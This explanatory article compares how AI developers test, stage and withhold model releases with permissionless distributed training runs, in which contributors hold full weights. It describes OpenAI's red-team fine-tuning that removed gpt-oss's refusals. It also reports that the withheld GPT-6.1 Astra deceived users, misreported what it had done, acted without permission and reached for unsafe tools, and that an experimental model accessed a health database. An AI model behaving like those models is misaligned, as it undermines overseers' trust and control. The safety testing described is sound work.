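# Release decisions for AI models trained on permissionless networks

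## What a release decision involves, and what permissionless training is

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, its *weights*. It learns these numbers in training by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, measuring the error, and adjusting the weights slightly, over trillions of words. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

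Companies train most well-known models in data centres they control. When training ends, only the company has the weights. The release decision is its choice of whether anyone else may use the model, through which channel and from what date.

Over the past few years, several groups have trained language models on computers that belong to many different people and exchange data over the internet. In most of these networks, each participant's machine holds a complete copy of the model. Some networks also post copies for anyone to download while training continues, and some accept anyone with suitable hardware as a participant. When anyone can get the model in these ways, it is doubtful whether anybody is in a position to make a release decision.

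### Weights, checkpoints and open weights

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment of training. Engineers save checkpoints regularly so that they can resume training after a machine crashes instead of starting over. A checkpoint saved before training ends is an *intermediate checkpoint*.

Nearly every difficulty in controlling a model's weights arises because training a model is much harder than copying it. One example is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 116.8 billion weights in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, and it runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years for one chip working alone. Copying the file over a 100-megabit household connection takes an hour and a half, and the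 copy works exactly as well as the original.

Training usually has two phases. Pre-training on a large, varied body of text produces a *base model*, which has most of the final product's knowledge but continues whatever text a user gives it instead of behaving like an assistant. In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into something people can use by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning), and they teach it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a pathogen. A checkpoint from the end of pre-training therefore has most of the knowledge but little or no refusal training.

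Outsiders can gain access to a model in two ways. The developer can host it, in which case users send requests through a website or an API (an interface for other people's programs) and the weights stay on the developer's servers. Or the developer can publish the weights for download, which makes it an *open-weight* model. The *pre-release interval* is the time between when a set of weights first exists and when people outside the developer can obtain it, so it never ends for a model whose weights stay on the developer's servers.

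### What developers do in the interval

The staged release of language models goes back to 2019. Citing fears of misuse, OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November of that year, starting with the smallest.

Developers have since added tests for dangerous capabilities, usually against thresholds they set themselves. OpenAI's rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" in biology if it would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

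A developer who plans to publish a model's weights also has to consider the worst model that somebody could make from it when testing, because outsiders will be able to *fine-tune* it (continue its training on data they choose). OpenAI accepts this in the gpt-oss model card, where it says that testing should cover a reasonable range of the changes a malicious party could feasibly make.

Some safeguards are built into a model's weights, mainly trained refusals, while others operate outside the model. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, OpenAI combined refusals with classifiers (smaller programs that screen for abuse) and later analysis to detect and disrupt misuse. The classifiers and later analysis depend on the model running on OpenAI's machines. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the refusals but can leave out the outside safeguards.

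A developer can also use *staged access*, which means opening a model to successively wider groups. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a release that went first to a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. Each stage gives the developer a chance to notice problems while the number of users is still small. If the tests go badly enough, the developer can choose *withholding*, which means not releasing the model at all.

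A developer that hosts its model can get the order of these steps somewhat wrong and recover, because it can still add a classifier, close accounts, or take the model offline after release. A developer that releases the weights can't do any of this. OpenAI writes in its model card that once the weights are out, attackers can train the refusals away and the company can neither add protections nor revoke access. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to finish its testing and take any precautions before uploading the weights.

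Not everyone regards this as a defect. Pierre Stock, vice president of science at the French company Mistral, has said that once a model is out "it's impossible to contain access". CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* explains that this also protects users from being cut off by a supplier. That protection extends to attackers who have retrained a model as well as to hospitals that depend on one.

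### The gpt-oss tests of 2025

OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss in mid-July 2025. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch for more safety tests because once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, the company's head of research, added that "this one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI released the models on 5 August, and they were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 (The Decoder).

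In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that developers of earlier open models reported how often the published version refuses unsafe requests, although a determined attacker will modify it. The OpenAI team therefore took the attacker's role, using a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning. They assumed this attacker had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

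The team first used a short stage of reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then tried to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by exploiting a software flaw to find a hidden string.

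One biology result shows why the exercise was worthwhile. On a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. Testing only the version for release would not have revealed the capability in the weights.

Overall, the results were less alarming. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI had placed o3, one of its hosted models, below High. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the team's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it did about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

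In cybersecurity, the extra training made almost no difference. Scores on the professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no model completed the simulated network attacks without hints. The team attributed most failures to general problems, such as managing time poorly and misusing tools, rather than to a lack of hacking knowledge.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High even after hostile fine-tuning. The company also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model did about as well, so releasing the new model would add little to what attackers could already get. Both findings contributed to the decision to release it.

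The tests were serious, and OpenAI let outsiders review its method. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, each of which had to be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI counts nine of them as adopted, but METR's table shows eight.

METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, but OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and did not share them. Outsiders can therefore inspect the measurement but not the threshold OpenAI judged it against. METR also observed that the attacker scenario did not cover better-funded parties, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

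Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a problem with comparing a release to existing models. If each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than what is already public, open models can become dangerous through a series of small steps, without any one release looking decisive. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

In the summer of 2025, the team measured what OpenAI's training methods could draw out of these weights. The weights remain public, and anyone can apply later methods to them, so a decision to release open weights depends partly on a guess about what future techniques will be able to do.

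### A preview before the weights: Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4, which Mistral nicknamed Le Chonk, has about a trillion weights. Mistral trained it in two months on some 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra*. The company opened a public preview through its API on 6 October 2026 and said it would release the weights on 27 October, leaving three weeks for testing. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions* reported that cybersecurity experts and government authorities would get a version with fewer safety restrictions, to find out what it could do.

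Training had not finished when the preview opened. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* quotes Mistral describing the reinforcement learning run behind it as "still in flight". Mistral released the weights of an upgraded version on 29 October, two days late. It told CNA that testing with governments and corporate users had helped improve the model's performance.

Mistral followed the proper order for staged access, letting outsiders test the model while it kept the weights and releasing them afterwards. It is less clear that the tests could have stopped the release, because Mistral had announced the date before the testers had done their work. The benefit it later reported was better performance, not a finding that the model was safe. Mistral could still have broken its promise about the date during those three weeks.

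*Mistral Large 4*, from news.at, reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks by Mistral's own measurement. This headline safety figure is also open to the complaint that Wallace and colleagues made about earlier releases, because it describes the model as Mistral published it. The OpenAI team brought refusals in gpt-oss close to zero with a modest amount of further training, and Mistral's licence expressly allows further training. The company concedes that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly.

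### A model withheld: GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI held a model back. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release after internal tests.

CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* gives the reasons. The model showed more deception than its predecessor and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting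 its work. The New York Times gave the same general explanation, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026).

Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. A new test checked whether a model would go beyond its intended scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra may have measured something different, so the results are not exactly comparable. Still, a good result for one set of weights evidently did not carry over to the next, even within one company's model family, so each new version needs its own tests.

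Withholding worked here because the weights were only on OpenAI's machines. The company needed nobody's agreement, and the decision took effect at once. The downside was also fairly small, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports, so customers in effect skipped a version.

However, the measure only keeps a model away from outside users and does nothing about accidents inside the company. Rai mentions that in a separate incident, an experimental OpenAI model accessed the database of an Australian health system.

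### Training among strangers

None of this required a finished model. The OpenAI team ran its hostile fine-tuning on a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss, and the users of Mistral's preview worked with a model that was still being trained. But OpenAI and Mistral did need to be the only ones with the weights. The way companies train gives them this control with almost no extra effort, but a network of strangers lacks it because of how several computers share the work of training.

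In *data-parallel training* each computer holds the whole model and trains it on different data. Write θ for the full list of weights and suppose that N computers take part. At step t all of them start from the same weights, θₜ. Computer i works through its own portion of text and calculates gᵢ, a list with one entry per weight that describes how the error on that text changes as each weight changes. The computers exchange these lists, and each then makes the same small correction:

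θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Every computer now has θₜ₊₁, and the next round begins. Over the internet, where connections are slow, the computers typically take many steps alone before they exchange anything, and they compress what they send, but the principle is the same. A computer needs all of θₜ to calculate gᵢ, so each participant must have the current model on its own disk or in its own memory.

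In *model-parallel training*, the model is split across computers. One might hold the first ten layers and another the next ten, and they pass intermediate results back and forth, so no single machine needs the whole model. This requires heavy, constant traffic between the machines, which is easier to handle inside a data centre than between households in different countries. Large companies combine model-parallel and data-parallel training. Their data-parallel copies are as complete as those in an internet network, but they all belong to one owner.

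In a training run over the internet, the *initiator* is the organisation that configures and starts the run. *Contributors* are the people and firms that supply computers. The *coordinator* is a program that records the state of the run and moves it from phase to phase. It is sometimes a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. *Validators* check or score what contributors send in, which affects whose work counts.

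Who may contribute to a training run is separate from how the computers divide the work. An *allowlisted run* admits only approved contributors. A *permissionless* run is open to anyone who meets the technical requirements, such as enough memory and a fast enough connection, without an organisation's approval. The initiator may never learn who the contributors are.

Who may join a training run and how much of the model each contributor holds are separate questions that are easy to confuse. An allowlisted run with data-parallel training still gives outsiders the full model, but the initiator knows who they are, could have them sign a contract, and could sue them. A permissionless run in which each contributor held only a fragment would admit strangers without giving any of them the whole model. Open admission with full copies undoes sole possession most thoroughly. Psyche, INTELLECT-1 and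 Covenant-72B are among the projects that have used data-parallel training over the internet on computers with different owners, and their rules on who may join differ.

On the first day of a permissionless training run, the weights are random numbers and useless. They become useful gradually, over weeks or months, and strangers hold them the whole time. OpenAI could fine-tune gpt-oss as an attacker would before any attacker had the chance, Mistral could let governments try its model before the public could copy it, and OpenAI could decide in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. These steps relied on the developer controlling access to the weights, and it is unclear how much of them remains possible in a permissionless run.

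## How weights leave a run while it is still training

Weights can leave an unfinished training run in two ways. The first is *possession*. In data-parallel training, each contributor's machine needs the full model to do its share of the work, so whoever controls the machine can copy the weights. An initiator who picks this method can't avoid that. The second is *publication*, which happens when someone uploads a checkpoint where anyone can download it. Publication is a choice, but some networks have made it routine, so nobody decides separately whether to release each checkpoint.

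To see how much time each route leaves, take a set of weights and a group of people, and let

W = (time at which the group can first obtain the weights) − (time at which the weights first exist)

This is the pre-release interval, but with separate values for contributors and for outsiders, who neither started the run nor supply computers to it. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld, had no contributors, and its interval for outsiders has no end. Tests can inform a release decision only if they can be completed within W.

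The definition of W needs an adjustment because networks don't save the weights after every step. If a run saves a checkpoint every 500 steps, the weights of step 3 never become available, but this doesn't matter because those of step 500 are a better version of the same model. W therefore ends when the group can obtain either the weights of a given step or later ones from the same run.

### One epoch in Psyche

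Psyche is a training network built by the AI company Nous Research, and its coordinator is a smart contract on the Solana blockchain. Its first large project was Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights that Nous planned to train on 20 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Psyche divides training into *epochs*, which are groups of steps, and contributors join or leave between epochs. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* gives 500 steps as an example and describes the cycle as follows:

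1. **Waiting for members.** The coordinator waits until a minimum number of clients, as Nous calls the contributors' machines, have connected.
2. **Warm-up.** Every client downloads the current model and loads it. If too many disconnect, the run goes back to waiting.
3. **Training.** The coordinator supplies a random number that determines which data each client works on. The clients fetch their data, do the calculation and send the results to one another.
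4. **Witnessing.** Designated clients check that the others are active and have shared their results, and send the coordinator a compact proof.
5. **Next step or cooldown.** The run returns to training for another step unless the epoch is complete, too few clients remain, or too few witnesses have reported.
6. **Cooldown.** Certain clients save a checkpoint. They upload it to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and send its address to the coordinator. The run then waits for members again.

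A newcomer can download the model from Hugging Face or directly from other clients, fetching different layers from different machines. Either way, it has the whole model at the end of warm-up, before it has done any work.

Each client needs the whole model because the clients exchange corrections to the weights, which are useless without a copy of the weights to apply them to. Psyche's training method, DisTrO, keeps traffic low with a technique similar to JPEG compression. Each client keeps a running average of the corrections it has calculated, converts it into a sum of waves, and sends the positions and signs of the strongest ones. The other clients convert these back into an approximate correction, which replaces the exact average in the data-parallel formula, and apply it to their own copy of the weights.

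The compression shrinks only what a client sends, not what it stores. The clients' copies of the model drift apart slightly because the clients never average their uncompressed results, but Nous considers the differences so small that in practice every client has the same model. The checkpoint on Hugging Face comes from contributors' machines, and Nous has no master copy from which the others derive.

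Psyche publishes the weights every epoch because newcomers use the public file to get started. Publication isn't necessary for this, since the direct transfer between clients would be enough to let newcomers in. If a network relied on direct transfer alone, outsiders would have to wait for the weights.

It is harder to establish when each Psyche checkpoint became public. In mid-November 2025 the Psyche Foundation listed four 40-billion-weight Consilience repositories on Hugging Face, last updated on 30 April, 15 May, 1 August and 14 August. It also listed six smaller models updated within the previous two weeks. The smaller models' names match the training data mixtures that Nous Research said in *The Next Phase of Psyche* it would test. Clients uploading during training would produce frequent updates like these. But the dates show only when each repository last changed, so they don't prove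 that a given checkpoint was public at a given time.

Nous had planned to release two versions of Consilience when the run ended, a raw one and one with a final stage of training added. Instead it described the run as a successful test and moved on to other models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison a Consilience checkpoint trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the original plan. Outsiders could obtain this checkpoint even though the planned release never happened.

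### The interval in hours

Suppose that an epoch has E steps, that each step takes s seconds, and that uploading the checkpoint takes u seconds. For the weights that exist after step k of the epoch, the interval for outsiders is

W(outsiders) = (E − k) · s + u

If a run uploads a checkpoint every 500 steps, as in Nous's example, and each step takes an assumed 60 seconds, the next upload starts 499 minutes after step 1. Outsiders therefore wait up to about 8.3 hours, and about half that on average, plus the upload time. They wait only the upload time for the weights after step 500, because those are the ones in the checkpoint. A model with 40 billion weights takes up 80 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and uploading it takes about eleven minutes at one gigabit per second or 1.8 hours at 100 megabits per second.

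For contributors, W is zero at every step. Each contributor's client calculates the new weights on its own machine, and the initiator never has a version that the clients lack.

Mistral gave outside testers three weeks with Large 4 before it was due to publish the weights. An initiator could get closer to that by lengthening each epoch from 500 steps to 5,000, which would raise the longest wait for outsiders to about three and a half days. Contributors would still have no wait. According to LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, a run that loses too many nodes saves a checkpoint and pauses until new ones join, so an epoch that ends early may make the wait shorter than planned.

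The formula also assumes that outsiders don't join the run. In a permissionless run, anyone with a suitable machine can join at the next epoch and receive the model during warm-up, so switching off the public uploads would keep the weights only from people who lack the hardware or don't join. This did not yet apply to Psyche's test network, which started with allowlisted computers, according to Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*.

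### INTELLECT-1: a week for outsiders

Contributors can have a model's weights throughout training while outsiders wait for them, as happened with INTELLECT-1. The start-up Prime Intellect trained this model, which has 10 billion weights, on one trillion tokens between 10 October and 22 November 2024. The run began with four *nodes*, each a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives a maximum of 14 nodes at once and a total of 30 contributors.

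The nodes used DiLoCo, which needs far less communication than ordinary data-parallel training. In each round, all nodes started from the same weights. Each trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then subtracted its new weights from the ones it started with. The nodes averaged these differences, and each applied the average to its stored copy of the starting weights. Every node therefore had the next shared version of the model at about the same time. Within a node, the model was split across eight chips, but all eight were in one server.

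The engineers had a practical reason to want a full copy of the model on every node, since machines joined and left throughout the run and some crashed. Jaghouar and colleagues list this replication among the properties that make data-parallel training suitable for such a changing group. Replication keeps the run going when a node disappears, because the others still have the whole model, but it also gives every contributor the weights.

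Newcomers got the model from other contributors. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT–1*, the post that opened the run, describes how every node ran a small web server that offered the latest checkpoint to machines that wanted to join. The company planned to let training continue during the download, but its engineers paused the run each time because nodes that joined without a pause showed small jumps in error at first. A transfer took 30 to 60 minutes, and new nodes arrived every few days. Along with the weights, they received the optimizer state, which is the set of running averages that the training program keeps. This let a contributor continue the training smoothly as well as use the model.

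The run had 30 contributors, but the number of people with practical access to the weights may have been different. At the launch, people contributed through Prime Intellect's platform, and the company promised to make it easier later for them to use their own hardware. Someone who sponsors a server may not be able to log in to it and copy files.

For outsiders, this run had a short pre-release interval after training ended. When training finished, The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* reported that the company planned to release the model the following week. The final model's Hugging Face page (Prime Intellect, 2024) gives the release date as 29 November 2024, a week after the last day of training.

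Earlier checkpoints apparently stayed private for longer. Prime Intellect's pages for two intermediate checkpoints, *INTELLECT-1-step-17000* (2024) and *INTELLECT-1-step-39200* (2024), list the same release date as the final model. Jaghouar and colleagues place step 74,700 about 80% of the way through training, which implies a total of roughly 93,000 steps. At an even pace, the run would have passed step 17,000 around 18 October and step 39,200 around 28 October. Outsiders would have waited about six weeks for the first checkpoint and a month for the second, compared with one week for the finished base model. Because the pages have practically identical descriptions, the date may refer to the release as a whole, and individual files could have been online earlier. Still, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* presents the checkpoints as part of the final launch.

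After pre-training, Prime Intellect and Arcee AI, a company that had also contributed computers, turned the base model into an assistant. They ran 16 rounds of training on example conversations and eight on people's preferences between answers, then merged candidate models in 16 ways. The other contributors had the base model, but they did not automatically receive the assistant because this work took place after the distributed run. Prime Intellect could therefore have withheld the assistant from everybody, but it could only delay the base model's official release to outsiders.

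Even the week for outsiders depended on the contributors, because any of them with access to a node could have put the weights online in October.

### INTELLECT-2: sending weights out to be run

Prime Intellect's next model used a different design, in which contributors received the full weights even though they did not train the model.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, by reinforcement learning. The model attempts mathematics and programming problems, a program checks the answers, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which only requires running the model. Trusted machines in a central location therefore updated the weights, while a permissionless group of *inference workers* around the world produced the attempts, some of them on consumer-grade graphics cards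 (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). Validators checked what the workers sent in.

After an update, the trusted machines sent the new weights to all the workers through a system called SHARDCAST, which cut the file into pieces and passed them to relay servers. Workers often started downloading from a relay before the last pieces had arrived there. Each worker then reassembled the model and compared its checksum, a short code calculated from the file, with the one from the trainers. The relays kept only the last five versions to save disk space, but the system did not prevent workers from keeping every version they downloaded.

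Here the contributors' interval was greater than zero, because each new version existed on trusted machines first, and it lasted about as long as the transfer. At two bytes per weight the model takes up 64 gigabytes, which would take about eight and a half minutes to send over an assumed one-gigabit connection. The company could have held each version back for testing, but the trainer usually rejects attempts that workers produce with outdated weights, so a delay of several days would leave the workers idle or make much of their output worthless.

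The relay servers' firewall accepted connections only from known, active workers, so outsiders could not download the weights from them, but those workers were strangers too. Jaghouar and colleagues say the restriction was meant to protect the servers from overload and attack. They also decided against letting workers pass the weights to one another, partly because that would have revealed the workers' internet addresses to their peers. They do not mention keeping the weights secret as a reason, and it would have been an odd goal for a model they meant to publish.

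Another security measure meant that contributors could earn rewards only by running the exact current weights. A dishonest worker could otherwise have saved money by running a smaller or more heavily compressed model and passing off the results as genuine. To prevent this, each worker had to attach a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations to every attempt, using a technique called TOPLOC. A trusted validator recomputed the calculations and compared them, and workers caught cheating faced a penalty.

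Prime Intellect publicly released the finished model with its code and data, and the technical report dates from May 2025. It is unclear how many days passed between the last update and the upload, so how long outsiders waited can't be calculated as it can for INTELLECT-1.

### Covenant-72B: small updates, whole copies

Among these models, Covenant-72B is the largest that strangers have finished training from scratch. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The company Covenant AI ran the project on the Bittensor blockchain. The run was permissionless, although each contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips.

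Each contributor trained alone for 20 minutes, completing 30 steps, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates with the others. To compress its update, a contributor sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, using two bits for each value and twelve for its position. It added the remainder to later updates so that the information wasn't lost. With these settings, an update is about 2 gigabytes, whereas the full model is 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

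Lidin and colleagues state that each contributor ran a full replica of the model, although the updates were small. Each contributor uploaded its update to a storage folder that the other participants could read. A validator scored the updates and chose which to use, and every contributor downloaded and applied the chosen updates, which gave all replicas the same new model. About every 21 minutes, the independent firms and individuals in the group each computed the latest version themselves, so their interval was zero, as in Psyche.

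This design also lets someone follow the model without training it. The new weights are the old weights minus the average of the selected updates, so someone who has one old checkpoint and saves the selected updates from every later round can calculate the current weights without the eight expensive chips. Lidin and colleagues don't describe anyone doing this, but their update rule makes it possible. Everyone on the network could see the storage folders, including participants whose updates the validator had rejected.

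The project's report gives several figures for the size of the group. At most 20 contributors could have their updates included in a round, and an average of 16.9 did. An average of 24.4 submitted updates, because the organisers wanted some contributors in reserve to replace any that dropped out. Over the whole run, at least 70 different participants contributed, as people came and went and the roughly 20 places changed hands repeatedly. The figure of 70 is a minimum because Lidin and colleagues counted identities on the blockchain, which can pass from one owner to another.

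For anyone trying to control the weights, 70 is the relevant number. A contributor who leaves halfway through takes along a working copy of the model as it stood at that time. If each of n holders has the same probability p of leaking the weights, independently of the others, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is assumed to be 1%, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 holders and 51% with 70. Real contributors are neither identical nor independent, and someone who left early has only an early version. The calculation still shows why counting the machines connected at one time understates the exposure. A single leak would also make the model available to everyone early, so any official publication date is only the latest date on which outsiders get it.

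Covenant AI published the intermediate checkpoints and the final one under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. It is unclear when each intermediate checkpoint first appeared, so outsiders may have received them during training or, as with INTELLECT-1, only afterwards. The chat version came later, from further training outside the network on about 14.8 billion tokens. It was the only version whose weights the organisers held for a time while the contributors did not.

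### The runs compared

Prime Intellect reportedly trained INTELLECT-3, released in late 2025, on a single cluster, by contrast. If that is right, no strangers held the weights during training, and the company was in the same position as OpenAI with gpt-oss, in that it could test the finished model and then decide who would get it. According to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*, the company named Parasail and Nebius as providers that would run the model for users in November 2025, so it knew and had selected these recipients. An organisation that favours open models can therefore still have a full release decision if it trains them on machines it controls.

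| Run | Who held the full weights during training | When outsiders could download them | Who published them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B (Psyche) | Every client | After each epoch, by design; exact dates unclear | Clients chosen to upload to Hugging Face |
| INTELLECT-1 | Every node: up to 14 at once, from 30 contributors in all | 29 November 2024 according to the model pages, a week after training ended | Prime Intellect |
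| INTELLECT-2 | The trusted training machines, then every inference worker after each transfer | Finished model: May 2025 | Prime Intellect |
| INTELLECT-3 | Reportedly only Prime Intellect | Not during training, if it used one cluster; outside providers named in November 2025 | Prime Intellect |
| Covenant-72B | Every contributor: about 20 at once, at least 70 in all | Final model: by the 2026 report; intermediate checkpoints: dates unclear | Covenant AI |

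## Who can admit contributors, pause a run or end it

A developer that can't hold back a model's weights may still be able to stop the training before the model becomes more capable. In a company's data centre, one manager can order this. A run over the internet depends on settings, programs, data, storage and sometimes payments, which different people may control, and the projects often claim that nobody is in charge. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, for example, Nous Research describes runs that smart contracts coordinate "with no human intermediary". But in the same announcement, Nous switched Psyche from Consilience to other models.

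### The settings and the coordinator

Someone has to decide what a run will train before anyone can join it. Nous Research made those decisions for Consilience, and contributors could only choose whether to take part. It chose the size of the model, an attention mechanism that DeepSeek had used in its V3 model, and three collections of web text and program code. It also decided to train first without the usual final stage on selected data, which it thought might constrain the model's creativity.

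Once a run has started, Psyche's coordinator moves it through each epoch automatically, so no Nous employee has to start the next one. The failure of one company server doesn't end the run either. "No human intermediary" is a fair description if it means only this.

A smart contract can contain commands that work only for the holder of a particular cryptographic key, such as a command to pause a run or change its settings. Nous doesn't say in its account of the architecture who, if anyone, holds such keys for Psyche. On Solana, whoever installs a program can also keep the right to replace its code later, or give up that right permanently. Nous and its development partner LambdaClass both call the system censorship-resistant, but even with the coordinator on a blockchain, that depends largely on who holds these keys.

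Anyone with the hardware could help train Covenant-72B, but its organisers changed the training several times during the run. The training steps on each contributor's machine were supposed to shrink gradually over the run. Around step 80,000, near the middle, fewer contributors were taking part than planned, so reaching the intended number of tokens would take longer. The team kept the step size constant for 13,500 steps, or about six and a half days at the normal pace, before letting it shrink again. At about step 110,000 the model stopped improving on several measures, and the team reduced a second setting from 1 to 0.65. Near the end, the team switched to better data. Lidin and colleagues present these changes as their own decisions and mention no vote among the contributors.

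The second setting, α, shows why contributors had to go along. At the end of each round, every contributor calculated the new weights as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α · Δₜ

where Δₜ is the average of the selected updates. A contributor who kept α at 1 when the others moved to 0.65 would have ended the round with a different model. The run's validator checked whether contributors were still synchronised with the main model, so the dissenter would presumably have lost the chance to have any work accepted.

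Nous publishes Psyche's code, including the client program that contributors run, and anyone can read it or alter their own copy. However, an altered client that calculates something different is no longer compatible with the rest of the network. The people who write the standard version therefore have a good deal of influence over a run, though they can't force anyone to install it. A contributor who objects to an update can leave or persuade enough others to refuse it too.

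### Who gets in

When Nous Research announced Psyche's test network, it said it would screen providers of computers "in a centralized (trusted) environment" and move to a permissionless network over time. Those interested in joining were asked to send an email. The company's first public test of the training method, in 2024, had used machines from known providers (Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster). Lidin and colleagues also classify Consilience as a run with whitelisted participants.

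Nous had a technical reason to be selective, because it couldn't yet check contributors' work reliably. Two honest machines that train on the same data get slightly different results, since computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. Psyche's compression adds further variation. This makes exact comparison very difficult, so Nous was looking for a normal range, using several measures of how far two results differ. Too narrow a range would make the network reject honest contributors, while too wide a range would let an attacker nudge the model in a chosen direction over many rounds. Nous called a practical solution an open problem. Until it has one, it can vet providers as a substitute for checking their work.

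Contributors also have a limited power to remove one another. If a client receives nothing from another client, it reports this to the coordinator, which drops the unresponsive client after enough such reports. Nous intends this for machines that have crashed. A large enough group could perhaps misuse it to remove a working machine, although the published design doesn't say how many reports it takes.

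It is doubtful whether Psyche has fully opened since then. In October 2025 a poster on Nous Research's forum asked how likely it was that someone with a new home graphics card would get to contribute meaningfully. A later Psyche run produced the model Hermes 4.3, and Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes 24 nodes spread across data centres but doesn't explain how they were admitted. Nous invites people to contribute computers to Psyche, but it may still require approval, so there is no good evidence that the promised permissionless stage has arrived.

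Even a network open to anyone usually has some system for admitting contributors. Pluralis, another company that trains models on contributors' machines, has an authorisation service that exchanges a person's Hugging Face login token for a place in the run. According to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, the service uses the token only to establish identity. Pluralis' *Running Agora* also describes a speed test, which rejects machines that can't download at 200 megabits per second and upload at 100, and a queue for those that pass. Nobody at Pluralis seems to judge whether an applicant is trustworthy. Still, if the company switched the service off, newcomers would have no normal way to join, though existing contributors might be able to continue.

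Contributors to Covenant-72B needed no organisation's approval, but registering on the Bittensor blockchain only let them submit work. A separate procedure determined whether that work would count.

### How Gauntlet selects updates

That procedure, in which a validator scores the updates and chooses which ones everyone applies, is called Gauntlet.

To score a contributor, the validator tries out the update on the current model and measures the prediction error on a small amount of text before and after:

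scoreᵢ = L(θ) − L(θ′ᵢ)

Here L is the error, θ is the current model and θ′ᵢ is the same model with contributor i's update applied. A positive score means the update helped. Testing every contributor thoroughly every 21 minutes would take a lot of compute, so the validator tests only some of them, on a little text. It combines the results in a running ranking, using a rating system designed for multiplayer games, so one lucky or unlucky test has little effect on a contributor's rank.

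A contributor could copy an update from someone else's storage folder and collect a reward without training. To guard against this, Gauntlet assigns text to each contributor and compares how much their update improves the model on that text and on other text. An update trained on the assigned text should improve the model most there. For example, if an update reduces the error by 0.01 on the assigned text but by 0.02 on random text, the contributor gets a negative score. The validator also runs quick checks on all contributors, including whether they are active and synchronised. Before averaging the updates, the system scales them relative to their median size so that no contributor can dominate the result by sending an enormous update.

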